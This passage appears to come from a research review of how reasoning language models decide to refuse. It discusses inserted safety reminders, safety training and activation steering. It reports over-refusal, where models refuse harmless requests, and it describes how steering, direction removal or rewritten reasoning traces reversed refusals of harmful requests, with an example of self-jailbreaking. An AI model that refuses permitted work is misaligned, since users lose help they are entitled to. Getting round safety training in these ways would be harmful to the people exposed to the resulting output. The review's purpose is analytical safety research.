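| Entropy below 0.5 | 90% | 19.2% |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% |
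| Entropy above 1.5 | 73% | 8.8% |

Inserting the reminder when entropy is above 1.0 gives nearly the same trade-off as inserting it when entropy is below 0.5. If low entropy marked the moments when a reminder was needed, reminders at high-entropy moments should have done clearly worse. The effect may be weaker at higher thresholds only because fewer traces received a reminder.

The reminder is also quite unlike a spontaneous question because much of it is an instruction to refuse. It opens with "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", but continues with a list of 14 forbidden subjects, a statement that the model must not respond if the request involves any of them, and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough.

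One of Kim and colleagues' comparisons suggests that much of the effect comes from the instruction. They had the model write a reminder for each request that only questioned whether the request was harmful. With these reminders, 68% of the answers were safe, which is better than 53% but well below 90%. Refusals fell from 52% to 46%. Kim and colleagues explain that the harmful request had influenced the generated reminders, often making their tone ambiguous. The same could be true of the questions that models raise spontaneously.

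### More refusal or better judgement

Ri and colleagues tested three ways of inserting reflection on their four main models. SafePath starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." PSR, the method from *Think Twice, Generate Once*, stops every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text so far is harmful. If the reply is yes, PSR discards the last 32 tokens and resamples them, up to four times. The check is never added to the trace. Their version of SafeRemind differs from the original. When entropy drops sharply compared with the previous ten tokens, it inserts only a short question about whether the request involves harmful content, and it does this up to three times.

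With this version of SafeRemind, Olmo-3-7B-Think's attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 32.5%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. The effect on Qwen3-8B was much smaller, and in the same direction on both measures:

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Harmful minus benign refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 → 80.8 | 6.0 → 11.0 | 7.1 → 8.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 → 32.5 | 21.2 → 44.9 | 8.2 → 22.6 |
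| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 → 33.3 | 38.5 → 70.4 | 14.2 → −3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 → 21.3 | 44.9 → 49.2 | 28.6 → 29.5 |

A model with better judgement would refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. None of the three methods achieved this in any of the four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly make models more inclined to refuse.

The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much more often each model refuses harmful requests than benign ones. A model that simply refused everything more often would gain little or nothing on this measure. Here the results are more mixed. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed, and Phi-4-Reasoning ended up refusing benign requests more often than harmful ones. Olmo-3-7B-Think got better at distinguishing the two, but it also refused many more benign requests. The average difference across the four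 models is about 14 points both before and after.

"Everything" here means everything that sounds dangerous, because the benign prompts were chosen because they tend to trigger refusals. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the reminder caused no refusals on MATH-500. The reminder seems to make models more responsive to signs of danger, which appear both in harmful requests and in harmless questions about drugs or weapons.

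The three methods also had similar effects on Phi-4-Reasoning. Its attack success rate ended between 31.9% and 33.3%, and its over-refusal rate between 70.4% and 71.9%. This is surprising because two of the methods add different sentences at different points and the third adds none. Something they share, perhaps the way Ri and colleagues restarted the trace, might have caused part of the change. Inserting a neutral sentence would be a useful control.

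Ri and colleagues also repeated their analysis of stance changes with the three methods switched on. Stance changes became rarer in nearly every case. In Olmo-3-7B-Think with SafeRemind, they fell from 1.43 to 0.30 per trace, and in Qwen3-8B from 1.20 to 1.13. Significant changes mostly became rarer too, but in GPT-OSS-20B, SafeRemind raised them from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace. Ri and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the methods suppress deliberation.

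The decline in stance changes shows that inserted reminders usually don't produce more of the back-and-forth in which late reversals occur. But fewer changes don't necessarily mean worse decisions, because if a reminder makes the model refuse an obviously harmful request at once, the model has no plan to reverse. The increase in refusals of benign requests is stronger evidence that reminders don't improve the model's judgement.

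### Training models to turn back

Training can teach models to recover after starting a harmful response, but it often makes them refuse more harmless questions too. Zhou and colleagues began responses with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response and let the model continue. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation gave a maximally harmful response in 70.2% of cases. Training on STAR-1, which teaches reasoning from written safety policies, lowered this to 24.0%, and SafeKey, which also strengthens the signal before the key sentence, lowered it to 12.4%. But the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 96.8% to 82.6% with STAR-1 and 78.2% with SafeKey. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training data with too few borderline cases.

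Ri and colleagues found that the two methods had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Each raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to over 70% and lowered its over-refusal rate from 44.9% to below 20%. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about safety rules, and the new traces may have overwritten some of that training.

Twenty tokens usually cover little more than a restatement of the request, so this tests early recovery. Two newer methods train on reasoning that has already gone wrong. *STAR-S* (2026) has the model reason over safety rules, starting from partial traces that may be flawed. If the model still fails to refuse, it receives a hint that the request is harmful and that the earlier reasoning may be wrong. Success with this hint shows only that the model can explain a refusal once it knows one is needed.

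*Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning. A second model monitors the reasoning as it is written and cuts it off where it becomes unsafe. Training then restarts from these unsafe beginnings, and the model has to return to safe reasoning. This comes closest to training the late reversal directly, and the paper reports clearly better recovery than earlier methods.

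The largest reported gain from trained reflection is in models that process both images and text. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), the model writes a first response, checks it against a safety policy and revises it. On one type of jailbreak attack, the average share of safe responses rose from below 40% before the check to over 90% after it. But every request in this comparison was an attack, so a model that had learned to refuse whenever it checked its response would have scored just as well.

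## Changing the activations: whether the signal causes the outcome

Inserted reminders change the text of the trace. To test whether the signal in the hidden states affects the outcome, researchers change the hidden states directly and check whether the model's answers change.

### Prediction and cause

A probe can predict every outcome correctly from information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the model refuses whenever the first is positive. In all the collected traces, the second entry equals the first, perhaps because it records alarming words that usually go with a refusal. A probe that reads only the second entry is then always right. But if researchers change a refusal's hidden state from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, the probe predicts compliance and the model still refuses. Changing it to $(-1, 1)$ instead makes the model comply, although the probe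 still predicts refusal. Researchers need these interventions to tell which entry the model uses, because the two entries are equal in every trace they collected.

Parts of the refusal signal seem to affect the outcome, since scaling down attention heads and steering on perceived harmfulness both changed the answers. Other signals can predict an outcome even when steering on them doesn't change it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these slips from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 configurations of steering with directions derived from this signal, and accuracy on 1,273 questions barely changed. The same code worked for refusal,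 so a programming error is unlikely. However, the probe was weak and detected only 34% of the slips.

### The trace held fixed, removed or rewritten

In a reasoning model, steering can affect the answer directly or through the trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two routes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which the model refused without steering. They then steered it away from refusal under different conditions:

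| Steering | Reasoning trace | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Holding the trace fixed means keeping its words. Steering still changes the hidden states that the model computes from them.

Steering reverses more refusals once the original trace is removed, 70% instead of 39%, which suggests that the trace's text contributes to the decision to refuse. The further rise to 94% suggests that the activations also shape the trace. Under steering, the model writes a different trace, which makes compliance more likely. In one example, the model originally considers the harm of a defamatory article about a US president and decides to decline. Under steering, it starts by choosing a president and never considers declining.

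The last row is the clearest evidence that the text itself has an effect. The first and last rows both involve no steering and differ only in the trace, and compliance rises from 0% to 48%. The abstract describes this as retaining 48% of the effect, but 48% is the compliance rate, which is about half of the 94%.

At least 7 of the 94 refusals reversed by combining steering with the rewritten trace needed both. Steering alone reversed 39 and the rewritten trace alone reversed 48, which makes at most 87 different requests. This assumes that the steering was the same with and without the rewritten trace, but the layers may differ, because Yang, Meier and colleagues tried many and seem to report the best result for each condition.

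Reblitz-Richardson also changed GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes in both directions through text alone, though the samples were tiny. The model refused all seven harmless requests tested when its trace began with an analysis that made the request look incriminating. It complied with six of ten harmful requests when the trace began with an analysis that excused the request, and with five of the same ten in a later run.

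### How far to trust the three figures

The experiment doesn't include a condition where the trace is removed without steering. If the model often complied without a trace, the 70% would be weak evidence about the effect of steering. This is unlikely, because when Jiang and colleagues forced the same model's trace to be empty, almost all of its responses to StrongREJECT requests were safe.

The classifier that labelled the answers also made mistakes. On 50 answers that Yang, Meier and colleagues labelled by hand, it recognised 88% of the compliances and 84% of the refusals. If it made errors at these rates in the experiment, a true compliance rate $c$ would show up as

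$$0.88c + 0.16(1 - c)$$

The observed 39% and 70% would then correspond to true rates of about 32% and 75%. The gap gets larger, so classifier errors probably don't explain it. (The 94% is higher than these error rates allow, so they can't hold exactly in every condition.)

A bigger concern is that the model might not refuse some of these requests consistently. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which gives one trace per request. A request that the model would refuse in six of ten sampled runs could count as refused. A new trace for such a request might lead to compliance even if the model wrote it without steering. Yin and colleagues got harmful answers from this model on 32% of JailbreakBench requests, so some of the 100 refusals were probably inconsistent in this way. Sampling new traces without steering would show how much of the 48% comes from this inconsistency.

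The original traces don't all support refusal either. In one published example, the fixed trace is almost entirely a plan for breaking into a corporate network, with a few remarks about the law. The model had refused this request before steering, so the refusal must have formed largely after the plan, perhaps at the step from trace to answer. Under steering, the answer followed the plan. If many of the 39 reversals were like this, steering would be even less effective against traces that clearly support refusal than the 39% suggests.

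It is also unclear what the steering changed. Yang, Meier and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests, so the direction may capture harmfulness as well as refusal, as Yin and colleagues' probe does. Steering may have made the requests seem harmless to the model instead of removing an intention to refuse. This would fit the defamation example, in which the steered trace contains no ethical concern. Yang, Meier and colleagues noticed such differences in some traces but did not test whether the ethical sentences cause the refusals.

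### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) divides the signal further, in a much larger model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules. It combines steering with replacing part of the trace, and it identifies three directions in the hidden states of GPT-OSS-120B:

| Direction | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
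|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | How harmful the request seems before any reasoning | Smooth shifts in behaviour, but loss of capability when strong |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | Brittle, with endless deliberation |
| Mismatch | Whether the prompt and the trace fit together | Immediate compliance one way, self-doubt and loops the other way |

The refusal direction separates refusals from compliances best, but steering along it controls them poorly. One possible reason comes from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal signal in directions along which the hidden states vary very little. Low variation helps a probe, because even a small difference between refusals and compliances stands out, but it makes steering riskier. A push of 2 moves the hidden states ten standard deviations along a direction where their standard deviation is 0.2, but only one where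 it is 2. The larger model may deliberate endlessly because steering has pushed its hidden states far outside their normal range.

The case study interprets the mismatch direction as controlling how far the model trusts its own reasoning. An invented formula shows how this could work:

$$\text{leaning toward refusal} = H + gT$$

$H$ is the harm the model detects before reasoning, $T$ is how strongly the trace supports refusal, and $g$ is how much the model relies on the trace. For a harmful request with $H = 2$, $T = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the total $H + gT$ is 2.5, and the model refuses. Switching to a harmless-looking trace with $T = -3$ lowers the total to 0.5, so the model still refuses. Raising $g$ to 1 with the original trace gives 3. Making both changes gives −1, and the model complies. The case study reports this kind of interaction, in which the model complied with some harmful requests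 only when the researchers changed both the trace and the mismatch direction.

The formula doesn't fully explain the results. If the direction affected only trust, steering toward more trust should make the model refuse more firmly when its trace argues for refusal, but it made the model comply at once. The direction may also affect whether the model reasons at all, or whether anything in the conversation seems wrong. The abstract doesn't give the sizes of the effects, so it is hard to judge how distinct the three directions are.

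### Removing a direction

In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

Removing the refusal signal also changed the reasoning. When asked about equipment for a drug laboratory, the unaltered GPT-OSS-20B cited its policy and refused. After the removal, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that the user might be a scientist, and it complied. This resembles self-jailbreaking and supports the idea that changing the activations can affect the outcome through the text the model then writes.

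Some of the unreliability comes from the model breaking down rather than continuing to refuse. With one of the two directions that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces did not finish, compared with 2.4% before the change. The unfinished traces, some of which looped while others were gibberish, received a compliance score of 0, the same as a refusal. The average score was 0.56, but it would be about 0.94 if only finished traces counted.

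The direction taken from the end of the prompt and the one taken from the trace were not very similar. In the distilled Llama model, removing the trace direction led to an average compliance score of 0.89 on requests that all four models normally refuse, compared with 0.29 for removing the prompt direction. This fits the evidence that the decision in that model depends heavily on the trace. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025), called the trace direction "caution" because it corresponded to cautious reasoning in the text. In the distilled Qwen model, removing the prompt direction had slightly more effect than removing the trace direction, so the pattern does not hold for every model. All these scores are based on 24 requests.

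Differences in method may reconcile the 0.29 with the 94% compliance that Yang, Meier and colleagues got by steering the same model with a direction from the end of the prompt. The two studies built their directions from different comparisons and scored the answers differently. Removal is also a more limited change than steering. If refusals average 3 along a direction and compliances average −1, removal moves both to 0, while steering can move a refusal to −1 or far past it.

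### What an intervention can miss

Steering can put a model into states that it never reaches by itself. Liu cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that steering moves activations outside the set of states that prompts can produce. If the answer then changes, this shows that the model responds to such a state, but the model may not decide that way in normal use. Even steering along a direction unrelated to refusal can sometimes make a chat model comply, so experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same size. Yang, Meier and colleagues report no such comparison.

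Such comparisons can overturn a result. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgements by steering it along a harm direction. In a repeat with matched sizes and a random control, the harm direction flipped none. In GPT-OSS-20B, the excusing analyses moved the hidden states toward compliance along the refusal direction, but about one in five random directions showed as large a movement.

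A safer method is to swap part of a hidden state for the corresponding part from a similar run that ended differently, so that each part at least has a value the model produces naturally. Reblitz-Richardson did this with matched pairs of requests in three chat models, but not in GPT-OSS-20B. In a reasoning model, the two runs could come from the same prompt, with one trace leading to refusal and the other to compliance.

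A successful intervention also doesn't show that the model uses only that direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) agree with Arditi and colleagues that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training. But they find that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in more general contexts, even five directions together did not reliably capture the behaviour. This fits the finding in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

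The evidence covers very few reasoning models. The comparison of fixed, removed and rewritten traces used one distilled 8-billion-parameter model, and the three directions come from one GPT-OSS model. Steering may also be weak for behaviors other than refusal. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction for cognitive biases controlled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but did not transfer cleanly to the distilled Llama model. They kept the steering strength fixed, so a different strength might have worked better.

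An intervention can fail even when the signal affects the outcome, because the direction, strength or timing may be wrong. Liu cites work by Zur and colleagues (2025) in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, although its hidden states still showed uncertainty. In Liu's own study of medical questions, steering did not correct the errors. But the related direction was evidently involved in answering the questions, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect.

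Keeping the trace fixed can also hide a signal's effect. When Yang, Meier and colleagues steered a direction with the trace fixed, 61 of the 100 refusals remained, which on its own would have suggested that they didn't depend on that direction. Only six remained when the model could rewrite its reasoning under the same kind of steering.
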